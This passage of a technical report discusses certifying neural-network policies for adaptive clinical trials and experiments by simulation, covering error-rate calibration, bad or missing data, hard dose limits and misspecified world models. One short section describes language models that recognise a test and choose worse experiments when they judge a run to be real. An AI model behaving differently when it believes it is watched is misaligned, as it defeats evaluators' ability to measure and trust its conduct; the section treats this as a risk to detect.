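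The network has to pass at all 322 points, so random error at any one of them can make it fail. If the true rate is about the same everywhere, it has to be about 2.2% for the network to have a 90% chance of passing. A test at that rate needs about 4% more patients than a test at exactly 2.5% to have the same power. Simulating a million trials per point would reduce this increase to about 2%.

At 100,000 trials per point, the total is 32 million simulated trials. If the network makes one decision per trial, at the interim look, and each decision takes ten milliseconds, all the decisions together take under four days on one processor. Covering the gaps is therefore practical for this trial. If the network uses only the running tallies, the exact method of Baas and colleagues is even better.

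### Setting the test by simulation

*Calibration* adjusts the final test until it is strict enough. Matsuura and colleagues do something similar for a single no-effect scenario. Yang and colleagues repeat the adjustment for every tile and use the strictest threshold.

Suppose the edge of a tile is 0.1 from its centre. The tilt-bound then guarantees a rate of at most 2.5% at the edge only if the rate at the centre is at most 1.90%. The analyst simulates 9,999 trials at the centre, ranks their test statistics from most to least favourable to the drug, and sets the threshold at the 189th. A new trial is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it beats the threshold is at most 189 in 10,000, or 1.89%.

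The guarantee is that the false-positive rate, averaged over the thresholds that repeated calibrations might produce, is at most 2.5% at every point in the region. Any single threshold may be slightly too loose or too strict. If the sponsor runs too few simulations or uses large tiles, the test usually becomes stricter and the trial loses power, but the guarantee still holds. A regulator may like this, because the sponsor bears the consequences of a poor simulation study.

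For a learned policy, the sponsor can keep the network frozen and adjust only the test. The sponsor should choose the network before calibrating the test, because calibrating 200 networks and keeping the one with the most lenient threshold would again select for luck in the simulations.

Calibration can also fail if a network can declare success early. If the network declares success at an interim look in 3% of simulated trials of an ineffective drug, no change to the final test can bring the false positive rate below 2.5%. Applying a stricter threshold at every look may not work either, because in a trial with several treatments, failing to declare one treatment effective can keep the trial going long enough to produce a false positive for another.

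Yang and colleagues allow the same random draws in different tiles, whereas the FDA prefers a different random seed for each scenario. Their guarantee holds for each tile separately, so it doesn't require the tiles to be independent. Sharing draws saves computation and makes the estimates vary more smoothly from tile to tile, so the strictest threshold is less likely to be due to chance.

### What the method found in two trials

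Yang and colleagues validated a design based on a published "basket trial", which tests one treatment in several groups of patients. Their design had four groups of 35 patients, distinguished by a biomarker. A Bayesian model estimated all four response rates together, so a good result in one group raised the estimates for the others. The treatment counted as effective in a group if, under the model, its probability of beating standard care there was at least 85%.

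The study used 7.34 trillion simulated trials and took four hours on a single graphics processor. False positives were well controlled when the treatment worked in none of the groups, the scenario the original designers had used to set up the model. In other scenarios, the upper limit on the false positive rate reached 60%. One peak occurred when the treatment worked very well in one group and not at all in the other three. The strong result raised the estimates for the other groups until the model classified the treatment as effective there too. Another peak occurred when the treatment worked in two groups.

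The original design was not meant to limit false positives in every scenario, so a high bound on them was not surprising. But a sponsor who simulated only the case in which the treatment works for nobody would have missed the problem. The basket trial didn't adapt, and its analysis was a written formula. A network's false positive rate could have similar peaks, with no formula to help find them.

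The second trial, which an FDA official had suggested as a case study, was adaptive. It compared three treatments with a control in up to 800 patients. At interim analyses, it could drop treatments, stop, or move the most promising treatment to a second stage. Yang and colleagues calibrated the final test to guarantee a false-positive rate of 2.5% whenever the response rate on each arm was between about 27% and 73%.

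With four unknown response rates, a uniformly fine grid was not feasible. Pilot simulations showed where error rates were high, and those areas got smaller tiles and more trials. Some tiles needed only 2,048 trials, while others received up to 524,288. The 960 billion simulated trials, spread over 38.6 million tiles, took five days on one graphics processor.

The guarantee was fairly tight. Yang and colleagues estimate that, at the worst point, allowing for the limited number of simulations lowered the test's false-positive rate by 0.16 percentage points from the permitted 2.5%, and the tilt-bound lowered it by another 0.06. The actual rate there was probably about 2.3%.

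The false-positive rate was highest when two treatments and the control all worked about 62% of the time and the third treatment worked only 27% of the time. Most designers would not look for the worst case there. The third treatment's poor result apparently made the Bayesian model estimate that the arms were less alike, so its estimate for each treatment depended less on data from the other arms. That made a false positive for one of the other two treatments more likely.

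A response rate of 27% was also the edge of the certified region. When Yang and colleagues lowered the third treatment's response rate further, the false-positive rate rose to about 3.1%. A treatment that works in only 10% of patients is quite possible in a real trial, so the sponsor would have needed to certify a larger region from the start, which takes more computation.

Yang and colleagues also mention using the real data to narrow the range. The analyst calculates a 99.9% confidence region for the unknown response rates and requires a false-positive rate of at most 2.4% for every value inside it. The region misses the true rates 0.1% of the time, so the overall false-positive rate is still at most 2.5%. The sponsor must fix this procedure before the trial and be able to simulate whatever region the data produce.

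### How far this extends to learned policies

The amount of computation needed depends mostly on the number of unknown parameters in the trial, not on the complexity of the policy. With 50 values for each parameter, one parameter needs 50 points, two need 2,500 and four need 6.25 million. Yang and colleagues' examples show that four parameters are feasible with up to trillions of simulations. They expect the limit to rise as computing gets cheaper and the choice of tiles improves.

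The size of the grid doesn't depend on the number of weights in the network. Matsuura's network has about 71,000 weights, but for a drug with no effect, a one-dimensional grid of response variances would be enough. To limit false claims about each dose separately, the sponsor would also need to cover cases in which some doses work and others don't, which adds as many as four more parameters.

The size of the network does affect how long each simulated trial takes. The network in Iqbal and Rainforth's study is small and makes one decision per trial. To choose the size of the first stage, they simulated 100 options 400,000 times each, or 40 million trials, in less than three minutes on a laptop processor. At that speed, 960 billion trials would take about 50 days. With a network that takes ten milliseconds per decision, they would take about 300 years on one processor. Simulating a grid of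 this size would take too long if a large language model chose the experiments, although a grid with one unknown parameter might be manageable.

The method also requires a formula for how the probability of the data depends on the parameters. Yang and colleagues' results cover the *exponential family*, which includes the normal, binomial, Poisson and gamma distributions, and some common regression models. Their case studies used only normal and binomial data. The results don't cover epidemic simulators of the kind used with *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design*, because those simulators have no such formula. The grid also leaves out practical unknowns such as enrolment speed, so the sponsor would have to repeat the whole simulation study at each speed it considers plausible.

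If the real outcomes don't follow the assumed family of distributions, the guarantee may not hold, however many trials the sponsor has simulated. But the guarantee does cover bugs in the policy's code. The simulations run the same program that will run in the trial, so any bug has already affected the simulated error rate.

Yang and colleagues describe calibrating a neural network that sets randomisation probabilities or stopping decisions as a "more speculative" use of their method, and no one appears to have published an attempt. Iqbal and Rainforth's trial would be a good place to start because it has normally distributed outcomes, two unknown treatment effects and a small, fast network. The trial's combination test also has a proven false-positive limit, so researchers could compare the limit they get from simulation with one they know to be correct.

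## What simulated tests miss when the policy cannot be read

None of the error-rate guarantees described so far depends on understanding the network, and a more complicated policy needs hardly any more simulated trials. The tilt-bound of Yang and colleagues can also bound any quantity that lies between two fixed limits, from above or below. A sponsor can therefore prove, without inspecting the network's weights, that power never falls below 80% between the simulated points.

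Being able to read a rule may also help less than expected. The basket trial described earlier used a written formula, but mapping its false-positive rate still took trillions of simulated trials.

Even absurd behaviour on rare histories has little effect on an error rate. If a network goes wrong only on histories that together occur in one trial in 100,000, its mistakes can add at most 0.001 percentage points to the false-positive rate. As long as real patients behave like the simulated ones, simulation can certify an opaque policy as well as it can a written rule.

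Opacity matters when reviewers have to reason about something that nobody has simulated.

### Skipping scenarios

ICH suggests monotonicity arguments as one way to justify a grid of scenarios. In the earlier example, where a drug needed nine responders among 20 patients, one calculation at a 20% response rate covered every lower rate. With two such groups, one scenario with a 20% rate in both covers every combination of lower rates.

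If a network decides when to stop each group, the sponsor can't assume that simulating one combination of response rates is enough. With two groups and 50 response rates to test in each, there are 2,500 combinations, or 250 million simulated trials at 100,000 per combination. The sponsor can still get the certificate, but at ten milliseconds per trial the simulations take a month on one processor instead of 17 minutes.

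In a very small trial, the sponsor can recover the argument by checking every possible sequence of responses. One group of 20 patients can produce about a million sequences. A program can run the network on all of them and check whether turning a failure into a response ever turns a positive result into a negative one. If it never does, a simulation at a 20% response rate covers every lower rate. The check takes about three hours at ten milliseconds per decision. With 100 patients there are about 10<sup>30</sup> sequences, which is too many to check.

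Reviewers can also misjudge which problems are easy for a policy. *Sequential Bayesian experimental designs via reinforcement learning* (2022) compared networks trained to find three hidden sources, scattered around a centre with a standard deviation of 40. Deep adaptive design did best. When the sources were scattered half as widely, which should make them easier to find, it did worse, while a network trained by reinforcement learning did better. A reviewer who assumed that results on the harder problem would hold on the easier one would have been wrong.

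### Histories the simulator never produces

Real histories contain missed visits, typing errors and results in the wrong units. These problems can lead to bad decisions under a written rule as well as a network. A reader can work out how bad from the written rule, but has to run the network on the faulty data to find out. If someone enters 100 responders instead of 10, for example, the two-to-one rule will at worst send two thirds of the remaining patients to the wrong arm.

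The location network in *Step-DAD* computes every decision from a sum over all the results so far, and when inputs are very large, its layers' outputs grow roughly in proportion to them. A reading 1,000 times too large could therefore outweigh all the others for the rest of the experiment.

A policy can also receive valid results unlike those it saw in training. As the distribution of the sources' positions moved further from the one used in training, the fixed network's information gain fell to essentially zero. In another test, a network trained to ask 20 questions about delayed rewards had to ask 40. From question 17 onwards it gained about 1.0 nats, compared with 4.2 for a version retrained after questions 8 and 16. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* also acknowledges that its policy would need retraining after a large change in the prior.

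Networks don't always fail this badly. In *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design*, Barlas and Salako (2025) trained networks to locate two hidden objects, then tested them on one to five. The table shows the information in nats gained from 30 measurements by networks trained with the method Blau and colleagues used.

| Hidden objects | Network | Random measurements | Network's advantage |
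|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 (as in training) | 11.7 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 11.1 | 10.3 | 0.7 |

With five objects, most of the network's advantage is gone. But in a task where people compare baskets of goods, doubling the noise in their answers left the network's advantage unchanged at about 2.6 nats. The training method that did best with two objects did not always do best with other numbers of objects. A sponsor therefore can't assume that the network with the highest score in the test simulator will perform best under unexpected conditions.

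Researchers have studied bad data more closely in inference networks, which estimate unknown parameters from results and also learn only from simulated data. Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* that, for one standard type of these networks, a small share of bad data can have unlimited influence on the estimate.

*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct for bad data without changing the network. It replaces the network's input summary with the one whose simulated data best match the bulk of the real data. In one example, 20 of 100 measurements are off by 8 units. If all the errors go the same way, the average moves by 1.6 units, which can mislead a network that relies on a summary like the average. With the replacement summary,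 the network recovers the true parameters. But the method replaces the summary only if a detector flags a problem, and the detector missed some smaller errors, so moderately wrong values could do more damage than wildly wrong ones. The method also worked less well when a large share of the data was bad.

Missing results are a more ordinary problem. The program has to fill them in with some value, often zero. Suppose a trial records a response as 1 and no response as 0. If half the patients on one arm respond but 30% miss their visit, the arm appears to have a response rate of 35%, and the network may move patients to the other arm.

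*Robust Simulation-Based Inference under Missing Data via Neural Processes* (Verma, Bharti and Garg, 2025) shows the same effect in an inference network for a population model. The network received zeros for the missing values, along with markers showing which values were missing, but its estimates still drifted further from the truth as more data went missing. The paper proves that estimates are generally biased whenever the filled-in values don't follow the true distribution of the missing ones. Training on simulated missing data helps, but the simulator has to reproduce the reasons the data are missing. This is hardest when a result is missing because of its value, for example when the sickest patients stay at home.

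The simplest defence is a program that checks each result before the network receives it, rejects impossible values and suspends the adaptation if too many results are missing. ICH already expects sponsors to clean the data before an interim analysis, if necessary by formally locking the database. Such cleaning is practical for a network that acts two or three times in a trial, but difficult for one that acts after every patient. Checks can't catch a wrong value that looks normal, so the sponsor should also add missing results and recording errors to the test simulator.

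### A committee that cannot follow the rule

ICH asks that the committee monitoring a trial understand and support the adaptation rule in advance, and that the rule be described clearly, for example with a formula for the new sample size. A list of a learned policy's weights wouldn't help the committee much in understanding its rule.

Suppose two thirds of patients have responded on a high dose and half on a low dose, and the network recommends giving the next ten patients the low dose. It may do so for a good reason, such as that few patients have had the low dose and more data would make the final comparison more precise, or because someone entered a result incorrectly. The committee sees the same recommendation in both cases.

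Planning ahead makes this harder, because a step in a good plan can look like a mistake. The policy that divides a line into three equal pieces doesn't start with the best single cut. Barlas and Salako saw hints of this in the task with baskets of goods, where the networks that finished best seemed to gain less information than others at first. A committee that rejected every odd-looking step might remove much of the benefit of a learned policy, but accepting them all would offer no protection against faults.

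The sponsor could help by simulating the rest of the trial from the current history, say 10,000 times with the network's recommendation and 10,000 times with the committee's preferred alternative. If the recommendation leads to lower power or more harm, the committee has a reason to reject it. But the simulations rely on a model of the patients, and if the network learned from the same model, they can't reveal an error in that model.

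Giving the network fewer options also helps. ICH suggests rules with only a few possible sample sizes, because otherwise someone who knows the rule and learns the new size could work out the interim result. A network limited to three allocations would also be easier for a committee to discuss in advance.

### Language models that recognise a test

A small design network can't detect that it is being tested. The location network in *Step-DAD* has about 25,000 weights and receives only the position and strength of each measurement, so it returns the same design for a simulated history as for a real one with the same numbers.

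A large language model that plans experiments receives text, which may contain clues about whether the experiment is real. Some models generate text expressing suspicion that they are being tested.

A model that detects a test may behave differently during it. Suppose a model chooses a good experiment 90% of the time when it classifies the experiment as simulated, and 70% of the time when it classifies it as real. Simulated tests would then show 90%, and running more of them wouldn't reveal the 70% rate.

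The sponsor can make the simulated requests as similar to real ones as possible, including their formatting and untidy data. It can also compare the model's choices in real experiments with its choices in simulated copies. This comparison could still miss a difference that appears only in situations it doesn't cover.

### Searching for failures

Random simulation finds rare failures slowly. A search program can instead start from an ordinary history, try changing each result in turn, keep the change that raises the recommended dose most, and repeat. With 30 yes/no results and ten rounds, this takes 300 runs of the network, or three seconds at ten milliseconds each.

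The same approach works for scenarios, as the pilot simulations of Yang and colleagues showed.

When a search finds a failure, the developer can fix it but still doesn't know how often it would happen, because the history that causes it might require ten unlikely results in a row. If the search finds nothing, the developer can't use the rule of three to limit the failure rate, because the program didn't choose the histories at random. The developer may also have trained the network to pass that search, so a regulator should run a different one.

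### Replacing the network with something readable

A sponsor could use a network to discover a good strategy, write a simpler rule that imitates it, and certify the rule. For example, someone could write down the spiral search that Foster and colleagues' location network learned.

The real trial then has to use the written rule. Certifying the rule but running the network isn't safe, even if they nearly always agree. If they agree on 99% of decisions and a trial has 40 decisions, they will differ at least once in about a third of trials, assuming the differences are independent.

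*Step-DAD* gives some idea of how much information is lost by using a written rule instead of a learned network. In its test on questions about delayed rewards, a rule from psychology that adjusts the sum on offer after each answer gained 3.5 nats over 20 questions. The learned network gained 4.8, and an optimised fixed list of questions gained 2.5. The psychologists' rule is older than the network, and a rule fitted to the network might do better. On some other tasks a sponsor may not need an adaptive rule, since Kerrigan and colleagues found that well-tuned fixed designs did surprisingly well.

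For a simple trial, a table can replace the network exactly. If a network for the 100-patient trial uses only the running tallies, it has about 4.4 million possible inputs. A program can record the network's output for each one in about 12 hours, and the sponsor can submit the resulting table instead. A reviewer couldn't read every row but could search the table, for instance for every case in which the network abandons an arm with fewer than ten patients. An impossible tally wouldn't be in the table, so it would produce an error instead of an assignment.

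### Proving limits on the network's output

When a table would be too large, a program may be able to prove limits on the network's output for a whole range of inputs. Suppose a tiny network sets the dose to

2 + max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1),

where *x* is a measurement between 0 and 3. The first maximum is between 0 and 3 and the second is between 0 and 2, so the dose must be between 0 and 5. This is correct but much too wide, because it ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same *x*. Splitting the range at *x* = 1 gives the exact answer. Below 1, the second maximum is zero and the dose is between 2 and 3. Above 1, the dose is always 3.

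Many larger networks are made of the same kind of terms but have far more places to split. The location network in *Step-DAD* evaluates about 3,000 maxima to choose a tenth measurement. Researchers have proved limits of this kind for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, but those networks have only a few inputs, while a design network's input grows with the history.

Such a proof covers every history in the chosen range, including ones the simulator never produces. But someone has to specify what the network must not do, which is easy for a rule like "never exceed the maximum dose" but not for "choose sensibly". Limits on individual doses also don't determine the trial's false-positive rate, which depends on how often each history occurs.

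### Hard limits

It is usually easier to enforce a limit than to prove that a network respects it. When a trial's sample size can change, ICH already asks sponsors to fix the minimum and maximum in advance. Some design networks have limits built in. For example, the network that chooses questions about delayed rewards ends with a formula that turns any number into a sum between £0 and £100, so it can't propose more than £100 whatever the history.

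Consider an early cancer trial with six dose levels and 36 patients, treated in 12 groups of three. The first group gets the lowest dose, and after each group a network proposes the next level. A short program outside the network applies three limits:

- The dose never goes above level 6.
- The dose never rises by more than one level at a time, though it can fall by any amount.
- The trial ends once ten patients have had a serious toxic reaction.

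The first two limits amount to one line of code:

next level = min(proposed level, current level + 1, 6).

If the current level is 2 and the network proposes 5, the next group gets level 3. Some claims in a certificate then follow directly from the limits.

| Claim | How to establish it |
|---|---|
| Nobody gets a dose above level 6 | Dose limit |
| Before anyone gets a new level, at least three patients have received each lower level | Step limit |
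| At most 21 patients get level 6 | Step limit, because the sixth group is the first that can reach it |
| No trial has more than 12 serious toxic reactions | Stopping rule, because there are at most nine before the last group and three in it |
| Average number of serious toxic reactions | Simulation |
| Chance of recommending the right dose | Simulation |
| Chance of stopping when a safe dose exists | Simulation |

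The first four claims hold for any network and any patients, as long as the program works and the staff follow it. Without the step limit, if the network never skipped a level in 10,000 simulated trials, that would show only that it skips one in fewer than three trials in 10,000 under the simulated scenarios.

The step limit is a more dependable safeguard against toxicity than the stopping rule. The program keeps its own record of the dose, so the limit works even if every patient's result is wrong. The stopping rule depends on someone recording the toxic reactions, so a cautiously designed program would count a missing safety result as a reaction.

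Limits can also make a policy worse. If every patient had a 25% risk of a serious reaction, a rate considered acceptable in many early cancer trials, the stopping rule would end about 30% of trials early. Raising the threshold from ten reactions to 13 would reduce this to about 5%, but would allow up to 15 reactions in a trial. The sponsor has to simulate the network with the limits in place, because the limits change which doses patients receive and what data the network gets next.

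## When the world model is wrong

A model is *misspecified* if no choice of its parameters reproduces the real process. For example, a model in which a drug's effect rises linearly with dose is misspecified if the effect levels off at high doses. The methods described so far can show that a policy performs well for every parameter value in a region. But if real patients respond along a different kind of curve, no parameter value in that region describes their response.

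### Double reliance

*Step-DAD* describes a "double reliance on the generative model", which is the world model. Developers use it both to simulate the histories on which the network trains and to calculate how much the experimenter learned from each history. If the model is wrong, the network trains on unrealistic data, and its score includes information that the real data wouldn't contain, as when the experimenter in the earlier example overestimated the accuracy of a water test.

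A certificate can add a third use of the world model if the developer also tests the finished network on that model, and a fourth if the final analysis relies on it.

*Step-DAD* points out that problems can arise even when some parameter value reproduces the real process exactly. If the prior gives that value very little weight, the network rarely trains on histories like the real one.

New simulations can show whether a network passed its first tests by luck, but they don't help when the world model is wrong. Every simulated trial contains the same error, regardless of how many are run.

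### Why training makes the error worse

Suppose an instrument can measure an unknown quantity at several settings. The prior for the quantity is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a measurement with noise *σ* brings an information gain of

½ ln(1 + 1/*σ*<sup>2</sup>).

At most settings the noise is 0.5 and the information gain is 0.80 nats. At the highest setting the real noise is 1, but someone entered 0.1 in the world model. The gain calculated from the model at that setting is therefore 2.31 nats, but even an analyst who knew the true noise would gain only 0.35 nats.

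If a typing error in the world model makes the highest of ten settings look like the best place to measure, when measurements there are useless, a scientist who measures once at each setting wastes one measurement in ten. A network trained to maximise information will waste all of them, because it will learn to use the highest setting every time.

The same thing happens when the errors are small and scattered. Suppose training compares 100 policies that would all gain 5 nats in reality, and the world model's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The policy with the highest score will typically appear to gain about 6.25 nats. If a scientist had picked a policy without using the model, the model's error for that policy would average zero.

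A scientist can also tune a written rule on a faulty model, but a rule with two or three adjustable numbers is less able to exploit the model's faults than a network with thousands of weights.

### A straight line that is really a curve

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how the yield of a reaction depends on temperature. It can set the temperature anywhere from *x* = −1 to *x* = 1 on a rescaled axis, and it can take 20 measurements, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. In the world model, yield is a linear function of temperature.

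The best way to learn about a straight line is to measure at the ends of its range, where a change in slope makes the most difference. Rainforth and colleagues note that this is true for any prior. A well-trained network would therefore take ten measurements at *x* = −1 and ten at *x* = 1, regardless of the results.

To certify this policy, the laboratory simulates the experiment with many straight lines. Each time, it fits a line to the data and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the yield at *x* = 0. The interval contains the true yield in 95% of simulations, for every slope and intercept.

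The true yield has an additional term of 0.5*x*<sup>2</sup>, which adds 0.5 at both ends and nothing in the middle. The fitted line passes through the average result at each end, so at *x* = 0 it is 0.5 too high on average. Its standard error there is 1/√20, or 0.224, which gives an interval of ±0.44. The interval contains the true yield only when chance errors lower the line by at least 0.06, which happens about 39% of the time.

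The problem doesn't show up in the data. A straight line can pass through any two points, so the measurements differ from the line only by measurement error. More data of the same kind shrinks the interval around the wrong value. With 80 measurements, the interval contains the true value 0.6% of the time.

The laboratory could have spread its 20 measurements evenly from −1 to 1 instead. That design gains about 0.5 nats less information under the world model if the prior is vague. The table compares the two designs, with prediction errors averaged over the whole temperature range.

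| | Ten at each end | Evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error, yield is a straight line | 0.067 | 0.095 |
| Squared prediction error, yield is curved | 0.200 | 0.118 |
| Interval at *x* = 0 contains the truth, straight line | 95% | 95% |
| Interval at *x* = 0 contains the truth, curved | 39% | 87% |
| Chance that a standard test detects the curve | None | 11% |

Measuring at the ends is better than spreading the measurements evenly if the yield is a straight line, and much worse if it's curved. The evenly spread design also usually fails to detect the curve.

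For the first design, the estimated difference in yield between the two ends is still correct, and so is its confidence interval, because the curve raises both ends equally. A certificate limited to that difference would have been valid.

### What the experiments found

In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test. They simulated 1,000 experiments of 100 measurements each, with a quadratic curve as the true relationship. They compared measurements at points chosen for information gain with measurements at random points, and scored the fitted model's predictions over the whole range.

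When the fitted model was a quadratic or a cubic, the informative designs learned faster than the random ones, and both ended up equally accurate. When the fitted model was a straight line, the informative designs ended up worse than the random ones, and they did worse the further the truth was from a straight line.

The same pattern appeared in a simulated psychology experiment in which people accept or refuse gambles. The world model was expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice. Adaptive questions worked faster than random ones when the simulated people followed this theory, but led to worse predictions when they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. Psychologists use adaptive designs to study such choices, so this error could easily occur in practice.

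Sloman and colleagues also found a simple remedy: making the straight-line model assume ten times the actual noise. The informative designs then did about as well as random ones. The benefit came from fitting the data more cautiously, since the measurements chosen under the original assumption worked almost as well when fitted under the new one.

In the yield example, assuming a noise of 2 instead of 1 doubles the width of the interval, which then contains the truth 95% of the time. But this works only because the curve happens to be the right size. With 80 measurements, the wider interval contains the truth only 29% of the time. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge that assuming more noise weakens the conclusions a researcher can draw.

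### Where the error comes from

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, divide the prediction error into three parts. Let *f*\* be the true curve, *f̄* the best curve that the model allows and *f̂* the curve fitted to the data. Then

E[(*f̂* − *f*\*)<sup>2</sup>] = E[(*f̄* − *f*\*)<sup>2</sup>] + E[(*f̂* − *f̄*)<sup>2</sup>] + 2E[(*f̄* − *f*\*)(*f̂* − *f̄*)],

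where the averages run over the conditions in which someone will use the predictions.

The first part of the error is unavoidable with that model, and the second depends on the data. In the yield example, the best possible straight line lies 0.17 above the true yield at *x* = 0. Without measurement error, the first part is 0.022 and the second is 0.111, so five sixths of the error comes from where the laboratory measured.

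The third part is zero for a straight line but can matter for other models. It is negative when the fitted curve's error is in the opposite direction to the best allowed curve's error, so the two partly cancel.

Tang and colleagues used this result to build a new score for choosing measurements. It starts from expected information gain and favours measurements that resemble the conditions of interest. They also train a second model to fit the data while making different predictions from the current one, and the score favours measurements where the two differ.

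The new score gave more accurate predictions than standard adaptive design or random measurement in all three tests with misspecified models: fitting a straight line to a quadratic, searching for hidden sources, and modeling drug concentration in the blood.

In the source and drug tests, the method that predicted best also chose the measurements that least resembled the conditions of interest. A reviewer therefore can't judge a design just by checking whether its measurements are well spread. The method also has settings that affect one another, and Tang and colleagues leave open how to choose them automatically.

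### When adaptive designs hold up

A wrong world model does not always ruin an adaptive experiment. In Barlas and Salako's test with baskets of goods, described earlier, doubling the noise left the network's advantage unchanged. Sloman and colleagues got good results from a cubic model when the true function was quadratic. A model with more flexibility than it needs can therefore be much safer than one with too little.

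The consequences also depend on whether the wrong model affects only the choice of measurements or the final analysis too. Rainforth and colleagues note that, in theory, a Bayesian analysis with a correct model remains valid even if a wrong model guided the data collection, though the data may be less informative than they could have been. In the yield example, an analyst whose model allowed for a curve would report great uncertainty about *x* = 0, because there are no measurements near it.

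The world model may be wrong, which is a strong reason to use one of the final tests described earlier whose false-positive limit doesn't depend on it. With such a test, if the model is wrong, the trial may have less power or expose more patients to the worse treatment than the certificate states, but the false-positive limit still holds as long as the test's own assumptions do.

### Allowing for error when choosing the design

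Developers can try to make a policy less sensitive to the world model before anyone tests it. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022) deals with a wrong prior. In its example, a doctor has two blood tests for a disease. Test A almost never misses the disease but gives a false alarm for half of healthy patients. Test B is wrong about 18% of the time for both sick and healthy patients.

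| Share of patients with the disease | Information from test A | Information from test B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.16 nats | 0.18 nats |
| 50% | 0.22 nats | 0.22 nats |
| 70% | 0.21 nats | 0.18 nats |

If exactly half the patients have the disease, the tests are equally informative. A doctor who knows only that the share is between 30% and 70% might prefer B, because its worst case is better.

Go and Isaac extend this to any experiment. They consider all priors within a chosen distance of the original and look for the design with the highest worst-case information gain over that set. An approximation keeps the computation small by reusing the simulations needed for ordinary information gain. In one test, the method changed which experiment ranked best.

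The developer still has to choose the distance, and Go and Isaac think a definite estimate in advance "seems unlikely in most cases". The method also treats the likelihood as certain. In the yield example, every prior in the set would still describe straight lines, so the method would not protect against the curve.

Overstall and McGree (2019), in *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model*, use two models. The *fitted model* is the one the analyst will use to analyse the data. The *designer model*, which can be more realistic, generates the simulated outcomes. They look for the design under which analysis with the fitted model works best on data simulated from the designer model.

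In one example, an experiment has 16 runs and three controls, and the fitted model is a curved surface with ten coefficients. The designer model gives each combination of settings its own average result. In another, the experimenter measures the speed of a chemical reaction at 20 concentrations, and the designer model adds a smooth random departure from the textbook formula. The table gives each design's efficiency relative to the best possible design by the same criterion.

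| Experiment | Ordinary design, judged under the designer model | Robust design, judged under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 runs, three controls | 7% | 85% |
| Reaction speed, 20 concentrations | 86% | 80% |

In the first experiment, the robust design loses little performance, while the ordinary design does very badly under the designer model. In the second, the ordinary design is nearly as good as the robust one, so the robust design helps much less.

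The 7% figure comes from a criterion that measures how precise the coefficients appear to be, not whether the predictions are correct. The robust design achieves this precision by repeating measurements at only ten combinations of settings. The fitted surface has ten coefficients, so it can pass exactly through the average measurement at each combination, and the data can't show that the surface is wrong.

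The yield experiment has the same structure, with two coefficients and two temperatures. Ten measurements at each end would be both the best ordinary design and the best robust design by this criterion. A developer could truthfully report that this design had passed a robustness check, even though its interval at *x* = 0 would contain the true value only 39% of the time. In the reaction experiment, Overstall and McGree score the error in the estimates themselves, and the robust design's measurements are more spread out.

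Other researchers change how the experimenter learns from the data. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) belongs to a family of methods that replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a different measure of fit, such as one that gives outliers less influence. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) criticises earlier methods of this kind as ad hoc and instead treats design as a single worst-case problem that covers both how the data arise and how the analyst learns from them.

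All these methods need someone to say how the model might be wrong. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, calls designing with a richer model "at best a partial solution", because the modeller has to be able to build a better model.

### Defending a test simulator

A sponsor can't prove that a simulator matches reality, but can make shared errors less likely and look for the ones that matter most.

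People who didn't build the world model should write the test simulator, and it should allow for behaviour that the world model excludes. If they programmed another straight line, they would catch coding errors but not the missing curve. They could instead add a term *cx*<sup>2</sup> to the yield and vary *c*, which makes the curve one more nuisance parameter. For the design with ten measurements at each end, the interval at *x* = 0 contains the truth at least 90% of the time if *c* is between −0.14 and 0.14. The certificate could include that range, and chemists could judge whether it's realistic. Each parameter added this way makes the simulation grid larger.

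The team should then fit the simulator to real data, preferably data that the developers of the world model didn't use. Even an excellent fit can be weak evidence about the planned experiment. If earlier chemists also measured only at the two ends, their data are consistent with any value of *c*. The sponsor should therefore compare the settings that the network chooses in simulation with those in the past data, and report how often the network chooses settings that nobody has measured.

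When several models fit the past data about equally well, the sponsor should test the policy on each and report the results separately. For example, if the interval has 95% coverage under three models and 39% under a fourth, the average is 81%, which is far from the coverage under any of them.

Past experiments can also provide a more direct test, but they are hard to replay with a new policy. If the policy chooses the new treatment for a patient who received the control, nobody knows how that patient would have responded. In a trial that assigned patients by coin toss, a policy's first 40 choices would match the recorded ones about once in a trillion trials. A full replay works only when researchers recorded the result of every possible choice, as in a survey where every participant answered every question.

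An easier test is to replay the experiment through the simulator without the policy. The team gives the simulator the recorded settings and earlier results, and uses it to compute a 95% range for each new result. If only 90 of 100 independent results fall inside their ranges, the simulator is probably wrong, because a correct one would get 90 or fewer only about 3% of the time.

Finally, the sponsor can reserve some measurements in the real experiment to check the model. Sloman and colleagues similarly suggest adding exploratory trials. The laboratory could move four of its 20 measurements to *x* = 0, leaving eight at each end. This would increase the standard error of the slope by about 12%, but the laboratory could then compare the average yield in the middle with the average at the ends. The two should be equal if the yield changes only linearly with *x*.

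One experiment would detect the curve only about 14% of the time. If the laboratory repeats the experiment on the same reaction ten times and pools the results, the chance rises to about 80%. Reserved measurements are therefore most useful when many experiments will use the same policy. In a single experiment, they can't replace evidence collected beforehand.

The limits on the network's actions also have to apply to measurements reserved for checking the model. In a dose-finding trial, nobody should give a patient a dangerous dose just to check a model, so its predictions at those doses will remain untested.

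### What the credibility frameworks require

Engineers and regulators have written general procedures for deciding whether to trust a computer model. The most influential one in medicine is V&V 40, a standard for medical devices that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. The FDA built on it in its final 2023 guidance on simulation evidence for devices.

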